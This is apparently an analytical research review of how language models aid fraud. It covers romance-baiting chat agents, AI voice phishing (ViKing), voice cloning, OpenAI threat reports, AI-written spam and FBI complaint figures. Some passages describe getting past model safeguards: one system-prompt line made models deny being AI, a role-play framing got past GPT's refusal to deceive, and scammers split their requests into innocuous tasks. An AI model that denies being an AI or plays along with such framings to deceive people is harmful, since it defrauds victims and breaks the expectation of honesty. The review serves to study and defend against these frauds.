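| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's summary gives the detection rate for romance-baiting as 0.0%, although the filters did flag some of these dialogues. The researchers read the flagged messages and judged every alarm to be a mistake. For example, OpenAI's filter classed a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Because a week-long conversation contains 210 to 350 messages, one false alarm in about 1,300 messages would be enough to flag 18.8% of the dialogues.

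OpenAI's filter and Perspective are designed to detect abusive language, and they missed every tax scam too, so their failure has little to do with romance. Llama Guard, by contrast, has a category for non-violent crime and caught nearly all the tax scams, which are full of threats and demands for payment. Romance-baiting has neither in its early stages, which can consist of hundreds of harmless messages, such as one asking whether someone has had lunch.

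The dialogues also stop before anyone asks for money, so even a perfect reader of the whole week would have found only a flattering friendship with a stranger who seems to be doing well from investments. That is suspicious to anyone who knows the scam, but it also describes some real friendships, and a filter that blocked it would annoy many honest users. The 0% result shows that checking messages one at a time doesn't work on the first two stages, but not how well the same filters would do on the third.

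The researchers propose judging how a conversation develops, for example by looking for rapid intimacy followed by a turn to finance. Two projects from 2026 take a similar approach. *PreScam* is a set of test cases for using a scam's early messages to predict how it will develop. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* presents a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. Its test set contains 278 conversations, but only 17 are romance-baiting, and half of those have 17 turns or fewer. A detector could do well on these and still fail to follow a chat that lasts two months.

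Longer examples from real scammers may become easier to get. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model plays the victim and keeps scammers talking. It uses the same skill as the scam agent, for the opposite purpose. But this could harm the scammer, who may be a trafficked worker with a quota to meet.

A harder problem is that each company may have only part of the conversation. The dating site has the greeting, the chatbot's developer has whatever the workers paste in, the encrypted app's operator can't read the messages, and the bank has only the payment. If a senior human handles the Sinker without a chatbot, the developer never receives the part about money. Companies can still find scam networks by other means, such as links between accounts. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) quotes OpenAI on a network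 in Cambodia that the company disrupted.

### Friendly by training, deceptive by instruction

A model can learn far more about a person from a week of daily conversation than from a few web pages. The scam agent kept track of what each participant had told it and adjusted its replies, which is much closer to what worried Kumar and Garrabrant in 2019 than any phishing email is. The experiment is the best support so far for their claim that human models make deception easier, because participants came to trust the agent's invented persona more than a real person.

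It's less clear that knowledge of the individual won participants over. They all got much the same agenda, including the sick day, and they praised warmth and attention. Training on human judgements already favours friendly, interested answers, so a model of what people in general like might have been enough. The researchers could have tested this with a version of the agent that kept no memory from one day to the next. If participants had trusted it almost as much, modelling the individual would matter less than the 2019 argument suggests.

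The researchers needed few changes to turn a helpful chatbot into this scam agent. They didn't retrain Claude, but added a persona, an agenda and software for timing and typos. One sentence telling it not to reveal that it was an AI was enough to override its training to admit it. They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", twenty times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

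But Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind a system crossing that distance because of an error in its construction. In this study, the researchers crossed it on purpose, as a syndicate would. The model improvised some of the lies, including the one about typing between work projects, but people had given it the role, so the study simulated misuse rather than model-initiated deception. The model deceived strangers, not its overseers.

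The model's role can be even more innocent in the scam compounds, where a worker who asks ChatGPT to make a good-night message sound warmer gets an honest answer to an ordinary request. Examining the model's internals would not reveal the fraud, just as it would not for a request to write a password-reset email.

### Fewer captives or more victims

If models could do the work of the Hook and the Line, syndicates would need far fewer people to write messages, and perhaps fewer trafficked ones. Gressel and colleagues expect raids on compounds to push the industry toward automation, since software doesn't need housing. This would benefit the workers even if the scams continued.

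Cheaper conversations would also change who is worth deceiving. A target is worth pursuing if

chance of paying × average loss > cost of the conversation.

Suppose one target in a hundred pays. If weeks of chat cost $200 in labour per target, the average victim has to lose more than $20,000 for the scam to profit, which is why workers drop people who seem poor. If a model cuts the cost to $2, the average loss only has to exceed $200. Hazell made the same point about cheap phishing emails, but romance baiting can do more harm because a victim can lose a lifetime's savings.

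The Sinker would limit this growth as long as people have to run it, because skilled closers are scarce. Insiders described the Sinker as too important to leave to a machine. A syndicate with ten times as many trusting targets and the same number of closers would probably pick the richest targets, so its income would grow faster than its number of victims.

So far, language models seem to have helped scam compounds reach more targets without replacing the trafficked people forced to work there. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to Myanmar. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software built on American AI models, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. His records show about 50,000 targets in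 one month, most of whom probably received little more than an opening message. The investigation also found at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025, though some may replace compounds that had to close.

AI can also make forced labour more useful to a syndicate. C4ADS points out that, with good translation, a compound can use workers who speak none of the victims' languages, so traffickers can recruit from more countries. One of the programs it examined uses AI to write reports on employees' behaviour from their computer activity, which makes a captive workforce easier to control. If each worker brings in more money, a syndicate may want more of them.

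Ling Li, a co-author of the romance-baiting study, thinks models may eventually replace the workers. In Ang (2025), *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia’s scam complexes*, she warns that governments may lose interest in the compounds once their own citizens are no longer at risk of being trafficked there. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst at Interpol, doubts that trafficking would decline, because the networks that supply the compounds could put people to other uses. Li adds that police would have fewer informants. Most of what outsiders know about these operations comes from people who escaped them, including most of the 145 insiders in her study.

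## Automated phone calls and cloned voices

Phone scams used to need a person on the line for every call. AI can now help in two ways, which news reports often treat as one. Voice-cloning software copies a particular person's voice from a recording, and similar tools copy faces for video. A language model connected to a phone line can hold a conversation, answering objections and steering the victim towards revealing a password or making a payment.

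Holding a conversation with the victim requires what Kumar and Garrabrant call a human model, but cloning a voice does not. Cloning software learns how one person speaks and nothing about the listener. Someone has to work out whose voice the victim would obey, but the fraudster can do that himself. Conversation and cloning can also be used separately. A fraudster can send a recorded message in a cloned voice, and a language model can call in the voice of an invented bank clerk.

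### Recorded scam calls in a survey of 4,100 Americans

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested how Americans respond to scam calls spoken by AI, in a survey of 4,100 adults chosen to represent US internet users. Fred Heiding also led the email experiments with students and older people.

The survey used recordings and transcripts instead of live calls. The researchers made the recordings with six AI voice systems, including products from OpenAI, Google, Meta and ElevenLabs, and with human voices for comparison. The scams concerned a MasterCard, a Gmail account, a donation, a grandmother and the police, and a sister in distress. Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, chosen at random from 37 versions, then rated the caller and said whether they would do what the caller asked.

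The study counts both "yes" and "unsure" as compliance, and by that measure 16.5% of people complied with the AI callers. Someone who is unsure might hang up or ring the bank, so fewer than 16.5% would have paid. Each of the 37 versions had about 110 participants, so the margin of error for a single version's rate is seven to nine percentage points.

The most effective call used a voice cloned with ElevenLabs to portray a sister in distress, and 36.1% of listeners complied. A human voice asking for a donation reached 32.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The title of the researchers' online summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, is stronger than the evidence supports. Two groups of 110 can differ by about ten points by chance, so the survey could have missed a sizeable advantage for human callers. The human baseline was also recorded, whereas a real scammer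 adapts to the victim.

Compliance depended more on the caller's story than on the voice. The MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls used the same five AI systems, but the odds of compliance were about three times as high for the donation call as for the MasterCard call. How persuasive listeners rated the caller predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. This is weak evidence that persuasiveness caused compliance, because the same people gave both answers after the same recording, and anyone inclined to comply will probably rate the caller as persuasive.

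The result for the sister provides little evidence about cloning. The researchers prepared the recordings in advance for thousands of strangers, so listeners had to imagine that the voice belonged to their own sister. A plea from a relative works better than a message about a credit card, but the survey didn't test how much better it would work in the relative's real voice.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated hourly profits. A human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour, while three of the AI systems would make between $1 and $3. They estimated that the tool would cost $16,120 to build, the same as the email tool. A single line would have to call nonstop for 226 to 655 days to earn that back. But software can make many calls at once, and at the same rates a hundred lines would take two to seven days, if the attacker can find enough phone numbers and avoid having them blocked.

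The comparison with US wages overstates the advantage of automation for a scam compound. If the researchers used the same wage as in the email study, $34.55 an hour, their human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before wages. A caller paid the global average wage of $2.25 would then leave a profit of about $5 an hour, more than any of the AI systems earns per line.

(Four of the eight authors work for Meta, according to the title page by Heiding and colleagues. Meta's own system was among the unprofitable ones.)

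### ViKing's live calls

In an earlier experiment, described in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) used commercial services to build ViKing, a system that held live phone conversations. One service transcribed the other person's speech, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote a reply, and ElevenLabs read it aloud in a stock voice rather than a cloned one. The system's only information about the person it called was a name. GPT refused an instruction to deceive people, so the researchers asked it to play a character who genuinely needed the information it asked for.

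The 240 participants were recruited online and paid to play a secretary at an invented company. Each received three calls in random order. Two were harmless, such as a call from a courier asking for the address. In the third, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all of them fictitious.

The participants had agreed in general to studies that might deceive them, but they didn't know that the callers were machines or that one was malicious. The researchers gave increasingly explicit warnings to four groups of 60 people. The rates below are calculated from the paper's breakdown of failed calls.

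| What the instructions said | Gave the information | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) | 65–86% |
| Don't give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) | 46–70% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 (38%) | 27–51% |
| The company has suffered phone scams before, so protect its information | 20 of 60 (33%) | 23–46% |

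The 77% is a poor guide to real offices, because those participants were told to help callers and had nothing to lose by reading out an invented number. The 33% is more worrying, because those participants knew about the danger and still read it out. The warnings evidently helped a good deal, although the groups took part one after another and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random.

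ViKing improvised well at times but also made mistakes. When asked for the chief executive's name, it made one up and added a history of meetings with him. It also gave a participant a false phone number for verifying the call. But it once introduced itself with the participant's own name, and it asked another person to put it through to "insert CEO's name here". It often interrupted people while they were spelling out a password.

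After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had noticed at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflates that figure. If it is accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who gave away a secret also noticed early on that they were talking to a machine, though perhaps not in the call where they gave it away. Many real companies use automated callers, so people may keep talking after they recognise one.

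ViKing's scam calls lasted 109 seconds and cost 39 cents on average, with 28 cents going to the synthetic voice and less than seven to the language model. Including failed calls, each success cost between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on the warning. Paying a person for the same 109 seconds would cost about $1.05 at the average US wage but only seven cents at the global average, not counting the time between calls. At 2024 prices, ViKing would therefore have been cheaper than human callers for an American fraudster but more expensive for a scam compound.

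Figueiredo and colleagues had no human caller, so they couldn't measure whether the AI did better than one. The nearest thing to a human baseline on live calls is a contest that KnowBe4, a security-training company, describes in *Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*. A human team beat an AI caller, and KnowBe4 attributes the win to a better cover story, which got the team valuable information early in each call. One contest is weak evidence about skill, and KnowBe4 points out that a fraudster could give the AI the same cover story.

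In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024), voice agents got secret information from a victim over the phone and then carried out the rest of the theft, including transfers on Bank of America's real website. A researcher played a credulous victim in every call, so the experiment tested whether the agents could operate the websites, not whether they could persuade anyone.

### Can listeners recognise a clone?

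The best recent evidence on whether cloned voices sound human comes from *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026). In this preregistered study, each of 172 people heard 40 short sentences, half spoken by real people and half by ElevenLabs clones. The listeners were 18 to 30 years old, reported no hearing problems and knew that some voices were artificial.

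Listeners correctly told real voices from clones 53.95% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 52.6% to 55.3%. The average listener got between 21 and 22 answers right out of 40, compared with 20 for guessing. Listeners judged 56% of the real voices and 49% of the clones to be real. Their confidence barely predicted whether they were right.

The recordings came from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025). Lavan, Irvine and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech and removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, real and cloned. Ivory and colleagues found that listeners who paid attention to breathing did slightly better, so the clean-up may have removed a useful clue. A bad phone line could hide the same clue, and few people listen for such clues when they answer the phone.

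Listeners scored higher in longer studies of other voices. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game about whether speech was real or fake. The players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61.3% of those made with commercial systems, which a fraudster would be likely to use. They correctly identified real speech 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021.

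Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine recordings. Part of the drop in trust may have come from the game itself, because the 2026 game had many more modern fakes than the earlier one, and convincing fakes in a test make people doubt the real voices too. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged 81% of real voices to be human when those voices were mixed with generic AI voices, but 62% when the same voices were mixed with clones.

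This kind of doubt can also be mistaken for skill at detecting AI voices. In the survey by Heiding and colleagues, most participants suspected whoever was calling. They identified 70.3% of AI voices as AI, but recognised only 24% to 46% of human voices as human.

A fraudster impersonating a particular person also needs the clone to sound like that person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played pairs of recordings to 304 people without mentioning AI. Listeners took a clone and its source for the same person about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) found a lower rate, 59%, with 1,290 listeners and the voices of public figures.

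The two results are closer than they look, because listeners in Tang and Groh's test said "same" for only 69% of the pairs of real recordings of one person. In both studies, a clone passed roughly 85% as often as a second real recording. However, most of these listeners didn't know the speakers. A mother might notice small errors in a clone of her son's voice, or she might be too frightened by what he seems to be saying to notice them.

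### Arup's video call and the false officials

The $25 million video-call fraud that Müller and Choong mention was a theft from Arup, a British engineering firm. Hong Kong police described it to reporters in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. An employee in the Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million.

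The supposed meeting was a recording. Police said that the fraudsters had prepared it from public footage, and that the figures on the screen gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee. The fraudsters had to know who could order a transfer and that a familiar face would settle the employee's doubts, but nothing made public suggests that they learned this from a language model. A model may have helped to write the messages before and after the call, but no public account reports this.

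In May 2025 the FBI warned that attackers had been impersonating senior US officials since April. The targets were mostly current or former officials and their contacts. The attackers sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages to try to build rapport, then tried to get into the targets' personal accounts. With access to an account, they could pose as its owner and write to the owner's contacts. According to *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says* (Vicens, 2025), the agency didn't immediately say how many people had received the messages.

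The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), published that December, dates the campaign back to 2023 and adds cabinet members and members of Congress to the people impersonated. Officials' relatives and acquaintances were among the targets. The attackers moved conversations to encrypted apps, where they discussed current events or asked for money.

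The FBI attributes the voices to AI but doesn't identify who or what wrote the texts. A voice message needs only a script, since nobody can interrupt it. A language model would be useful in the chats on encrypted apps and could have handled many of them at once, but a few people with good English could have done the same.

Criminals had already used cloned voices to defraud companies before chatbots could hold such conversations. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) lists a 2019 fraud in which a caller using a copy of a German chief executive's voice took $243,000 from a British energy subsidiary, and a $35 million fraud on a bank in the United Arab Emirates in 2020.

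### What each ability adds

AI seems to have helped in these thefts mostly by copying the face or voice of someone the victim trusted. A stranger who asked for $25 million would be refused, however persuasive he was. Emails from a supposed supervisor relied on the same kind of trust in the university phishing exercises, and cloning extends this advantage to phone calls and video. Nobody has measured how much difference cloning makes, and a good human impersonator or a hijacked email account might have fooled some of the same victims.

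These cases give little support to the 2019 argument. The fraudsters chose the targets and the stories themselves, so a cloning tool with no model of what people think or want would have worked just as well.

Modelling the listener helps fraudsters mainly by saving labour. ViKing could respond to whatever people said and, without copying anyone's voice, still got secrets out of a third of those given the strongest warning. Criminals have begun to use the same design. KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks* (2026) describes Balonx, a kit that researchers at the security company Group-IB examined. A language model conducts the whole call, posing as an invented bank employee called Carolina. The kit's existence doesn't show how many people criminals have robbed with it, or whether it works better than a human caller.

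Human callers remain important in attacks on companies. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *'Vishing' Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* (2026) cites the security firm Mandiant, which found that voice phishing overtook email phishing in 2025 as a way into company networks. Mandiant attributes voice phishing's strength to "a live person steering the conversation in real-time".

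An experiment could separate the effect of a cloned voice from that of a caller that can reply. Staff could be called in either their director's cloned voice or a stranger's, by either a fixed recording or a model that replies. The director could consent to the cloning, and the company could ensure that no real passwords or money changed hands. Adding a group called by a skilled human would show how much of the remaining gain comes from persuasion and how much from cheap labour.

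## What threat reports and crime data show about real use

Experiments measure how much a language model could help a criminal. To find out how criminals actually use these models, researchers can read the reports of AI companies that have banned fraudsters, look for model-written text in malicious email, or count the complaints victims make to the police. These sources show that fraudsters use language models a good deal, but they provide much less evidence of how many frauds would have failed without them.

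### Scam operations that used ChatGPT

In 2026 OpenAI banned a network of accounts that very likely belonged to a scam operation in Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, a city that news reports have often linked to scam compounds. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), some users held long romantic conversations with targets or used dating personas to introduce fake investments in cryptocurrency and gold. Others posed as gambling companies offering bonuses, or as police officers collecting fines for serious crimes. The network used ChatGPT to translate and write messages, help create the fake personas, and generate pictures of passports, legal notices and gambling sites.

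The fraudsters set the goal and used the model to translate, write copy and design graphics. They also used it to keep records of employees' debts and fines, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. Some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts and people forced to work in scams, so the model may have helped to deceive recruits as well as the people those recruits would later write to.

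OpenAI's evidence of harm comes from the scammers' own messages. These suggest that the Cambodian operation dealt with hundreds of targets and that some lost thousands of dollars, but the company couldn't verify the losses and doesn't know the total. By comparison, the Associated Press found about 50,000 targets for a single month in the records of one man trafficked to Myanmar. Either the Cambodian operation was small, or most of its targets never came up in its ChatGPT conversations.

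OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated fraud, in which another group in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia. Staff wrote some messages with ChatGPT's help, and an automated chatbot handled others. According to Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms*, the Telegram chats were romantic and sexually explicit and led to "tasks" that required larger and larger payments, and the operation did defraud people. Because software held part of the conversation, this case is closer to the romance-baiting experiment than the Poipet case is. OpenAI called this mix of staff and chatbot unusual, so such automation was probably still rare in early 2026, at least among the scammers it caught.

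In another case from the same month, users posed as law firms, individual lawyers and American law enforcement. According to Briefly, they asked ChatGPT for forged documents, including New York State Bar Association credentials. A forged credential makes a fake lawyer more believable, much as a colleague's address did for the phishing emails in the university exercises.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. It describes "what appear to be attempts" at fraud, which leaves open whether anyone paid. The groups used ChatGPT to translate messages, write social media posts and invent investment personas, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some asked it to remove em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of machine writing. SiliconANGLE also reports that OpenAI's safeguards blocked direct malicious requests in every case. The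 groups could evidently still use ChatGPT for fraud because many of the tasks they needed, such as translating a compliment, look harmless.

### What an AI company can't see

A company's threat reports cover its own service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform and that the people behind it may use different models at different stages. OpenAI began its Poipet investigation after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that scams are hard to recognise from chatbot requests alone.

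OpenAI's reports also can't show what fraudsters do with Anthropic's or Google's models, or with models they have downloaded. The phishing system in the Braunschweig experiment ran entirely on the researchers' own hardware, so a criminal who built one like it would not appear in any company's threat report. If bans push fraudsters towards downloaded models, OpenAI's reports could show misuse falling when it has only moved.

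OpenAI also publishes a handful of cases rather than a count of all the scammers it finds, so readers can't tell whether those cases are typical. It has an interest in appearing vigilant without making its product look dangerous, which may influence the cases it chooses. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that the people the company banned were adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. This matches what scam workers told Gressel and colleagues, so it is probably true of many scam operations. But fraudsters with the most automated operations have the most reason to avoid a service that might ban them, so the report may miss them.

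OpenAI's one statement about the overall balance is that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The company based this on internal signals and millions of scam checks a month, but it can count only the scam use it recognises, and the most careful scammers are the hardest to recognise. If there are at least two million checks a month, then even at three to one, people use ChatGPT to run scams more than 600,000 times a month. A scammer can also send one translated message to hundreds of people, while a person who checks a suspicious text usually protects only himself.

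OpenAI rarely learns what happens after it bans a scam gang's accounts. The gang may open new accounts or switch to another model, and the victims have no reason to contact the company whose software wrote the messages. These reports are therefore good evidence that scammers use chatbots for particular jobs, but they don't reliably show how much money the chatbots help them take.

### How much malicious email a model wrote

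Wei Hao, a doctoral student at Columbia University, and colleagues at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda made the first large estimate of how much malicious email comes from language models. They examined hundreds of thousands of emails that Barracuda's filters had caught. Nobody knows for certain who or what wrote any of them, but humans must have written almost all of those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

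This gave the researchers a way to check software that claims to recognise model-written text. Whenever a detector flags an email from before ChatGPT, it is almost certainly wrong, so these emails show how often it raises a false alarm. The researchers also had models write a varied set of emails, which showed how many model-written ones each detector missed. With both rates known, one can estimate the true share from the share that a detector flags:

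share written by models = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

In an invented example, a detector flags 2% of the old emails and 80% of the ones known to come from a model. If it flags 41% of this month's spam, models wrote about half of that spam.

All three detectors that Hao and colleagues used showed a steady rise in model-written email after ChatGPT came out. Their main estimate comes from the most precise of the three. By April 2025, models had written at least 51% of the spam in their sample, but only about 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a type of fraud in which someone poses as an executive or a supplier and asks an employee for a payment or for information.

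The detectors recognise style, so the estimate assumes that people who write spam without a model still write much as they did in 2022. If people have picked up habits from chatbots, the detectors may flag some human writing. Scammers who tell the model to leave out em dashes make its emails harder to detect, which lowers the estimate. The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda's filters caught. If model-written emails get past filters more easily, as the researchers suspect some attackers intend, the true share is higher.

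The figures count emails, so one spammer who has a model produce 10,000 versions of the same advertisement adds far more to the count of AI-written emails than a fraudster who uses one to write ten careful emails to finance departments. That may explain part of the gap between spam and business fraud. Spammers benefit from rewording because filters look for repeated text, while someone who impersonates a chief executive needs only a few messages. Many of those messages are also only a line or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyse. The 14% for business fraud may therefore be a larger underestimate than the 51% for spam.

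Model-written text was rarer in business email compromise, the kind of fraud where most of the money is. Complaints to the FBI in 2025 put the average loss at about $123,000 for business email compromise and $1,100 for phishing. If models had made targeted fraud much easier by then, fraudsters would probably have used them there first. But the data on model-written text are from April 2025, when the best models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the share has probably risen.

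Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that model-written emails were more formal, used more sophisticated language and had fewer grammatical mistakes. They weren't more urgent or more emotionally manipulative, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails rather than changing their strategies. Correcting a spammer's spelling hardly uses a model's knowledge of what people fear or want, so most of this use is closer to proofreading than to the psychological manipulation that worried Kumar and Garrabrant in 2019.

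Barracuda also thinks attackers test different wordings, as advertisers do, to see which get past filters and attract more clicks. Its evidence is that many emails are reworded copies of each other. That shows attackers make variants, but not that they record which variant works best. A spammer who only wants to evade filters would produce the same pattern.

### Why real phishing is so impersonal

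*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compares phishing that models can write with phishing that people receive. The researchers took up to 20 posts from each of 200 public Instagram accounts and had five models write emails based on them. They also sampled 6,000 real emails reported since September 2023 to eCrimeX, a phishing database run by the industry's Anti-Phishing Working Group, and used three language models to identify 3,937 of them as spear phishing. The researchers then used models to check whether each email had certain qualities.

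| Quality | Written by models | Real spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 75–92% | 8.6% |
| Credible sender | 57–88% | 15.4% |
| Persuasive | 78–100% | 32.7% |
| Natural language | 100% | 51.0% |
| Specific request | 79–94% | 64.4% |

(The ranges run from the weakest of the five models to the strongest on each quality.)

The 8.6% figure is odd because the researchers had defined spear phishing as targeted, personalised and manipulative. If the models applied that definition when they sorted the emails, nearly all 3,937 should have counted as personalised. The models probably applied it too loosely, since they classed almost two-thirds of the sample as spear phishing, while Czybik and colleagues cite an industry figure of 0.1% of phishing emails. Much of the supposed spear phishing may have been ordinary phishing that impersonates a bank or a delivery company. If so, the comparison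 shows only that emails written for one person are more personal than emails written for everybody.

For the generated emails, the models used as judges had access to the targets' Instagram posts, but they had no information about the recipients of the real emails. They therefore couldn't determine whether a reference to a recent order in a real email was a personal detail or a lucky guess. Two people checked the scores of 150 generated emails and agreed with the models on 97.75% of them. They also checked how the models had sorted 200 of the real emails, but the paper describes no human check of the real emails' scores, including the 8.6%.

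The test was also easier for the generated emails, because the models could decline to write if they found too little in an account. Google's Gemini produced 1,423 emails, while Gemma, a smaller Google model, produced 5,045. The scores therefore leave out some of the people who were hardest to write to. Emails that counted as personalised typically contained only one or two true details, such as a hobby or a recent trip, among many names and places that the model had invented.

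In the human part of the study, 70 people rated how suspicious emails seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. The model-written phishing emails averaged 2.75 and the real ones 4.44. The first group of raters found the model's phishing slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails, which scored 3.11. But the harmless emails were old office emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and they may have seemed suspicious because the raters didn't know the people in them.

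Even if the 8.6% is wrong by a factor of three, real phishing makes little use of what models can do. The score for natural language is stronger evidence of this than the score for personalisation. About half of the real emails failed on natural language, although any free chatbot could have corrected them in seconds. The software that extracted the text may have caused some of these failures. The rest suggest that many fraudsters hadn't bothered even to proofread with a model, or had learned that they didn't need one.

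Criminals have a financial reason not to personalise their emails. In Braunschweig, sending everyone on a fixed list a personal email written by the models, instead of a generic one, cost about 66 cents for each extra click. The generic email had a click rate of 5.9%, so a criminal could also get one more click, on average, by sending it to 17 more people. That is cheaper if each new address costs less than about four cents to find and reach. Personalising pays when the list can't grow, for example when all the targets work for one company, but most spammers can buy a longer list.

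The Instagram study also starts with an account and leaves out the work a fraudster has to do to match that account to an email address and get the message delivered. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* itself concludes that the main obstacle has moved from writing the messages to delivering them. If so, better writing removes a difficulty that was no longer stopping most criminals.

The real emails may also be a poor sample, because they come from people and companies that recognised an attack and reported it, and the most personalised emails are the least likely to be recognised. Some people may also delete their names before passing an email on. Real phishing is therefore probably somewhat more personalised than the database suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

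A success rate for real attacks would be more informative than any of these ratings. Microsoft's figures of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for ordinary attempts come from the experiment with 101 volunteers, so they don't measure the success of real attacks.

### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

Americans reported 1,008,597 internet crimes to the FBI in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Losses rose 26% to $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the bureau's first to count complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million. The table shows their share of complaints and losses for several kinds of crime.

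| Crime | Complaints | Share that mention AI | Losses | Share from complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Fake jobs and applicants | 24,688 | 2.8% | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 23,159 | 2.7% | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 0.4% | $216 million | 4.8% |
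| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

These shares depend on what victims notice. A victim may recognise a cloned voice or a strange video, but few people can tell that a model wrote or translated an email. Only 135 complaints about business email compromise mention AI. If a model wrote 14% of such emails, as Hao and colleagues estimated, and those emails worked as often as the others, about 3,500 complaints should have involved AI. The true number for this crime could therefore be about 25 times the FBI's count, though the comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different emails.

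iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI itself thinks the figures may be too low. The bureau compares the $632 million that victims of AI-related investment fraud lost with the $8 billion or more lost to investment fraud overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison can't show it. The same gap would appear if most of these frauds had involved no AI at all.

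Parts of the count may also be too high. It covers complaints with "AI-related information", and many fake investment platforms advertise trading software that supposedly uses AI. If the FBI includes victims who mention such a claim, some of the $632 million comes from frauds in which AI was only part of the sales pitch.

Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. But investment fraud, which has very large losses, makes up a fifth of the AI complaints and only 7% of all complaints, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster takes. If each of these investment victims had lost the usual amount for investment fraud, the average for AI complaints would be about $23,000 even if none of the others had lost any money.

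"Distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble, accounted for just over $5 million of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. That is less than 1% of the total, although these scams get a great deal of attention. The figure may be too low, because some victims may never have found out that the voice was artificial.

Americans reported $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and the FBI attributes most of this fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. All 34 insiders from scam compounds whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily. If their compounds are typical, language models played some part in frauds worth several billion dollars a year. That part may have been as small as translating a greeting, and the compounds were already making enormous profits before chatbots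 existed.

Reported losses grew faster before fraudsters had chatbots than afterwards, so the rise in losses alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Losses grew almost two and a half times in two years, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that period. Over the next three years, they doubled. AI may still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed even more without it.

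Even if AI had been necessary for every dollar of the $893 million, it would account for only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion increase in losses in 2025. AI's true contribution could be larger, because victims don't notice much of the AI used against them, or smaller, because many of these frauds would have succeeded without it. The FBI didn't record AI complaints in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to help show which is more likely.

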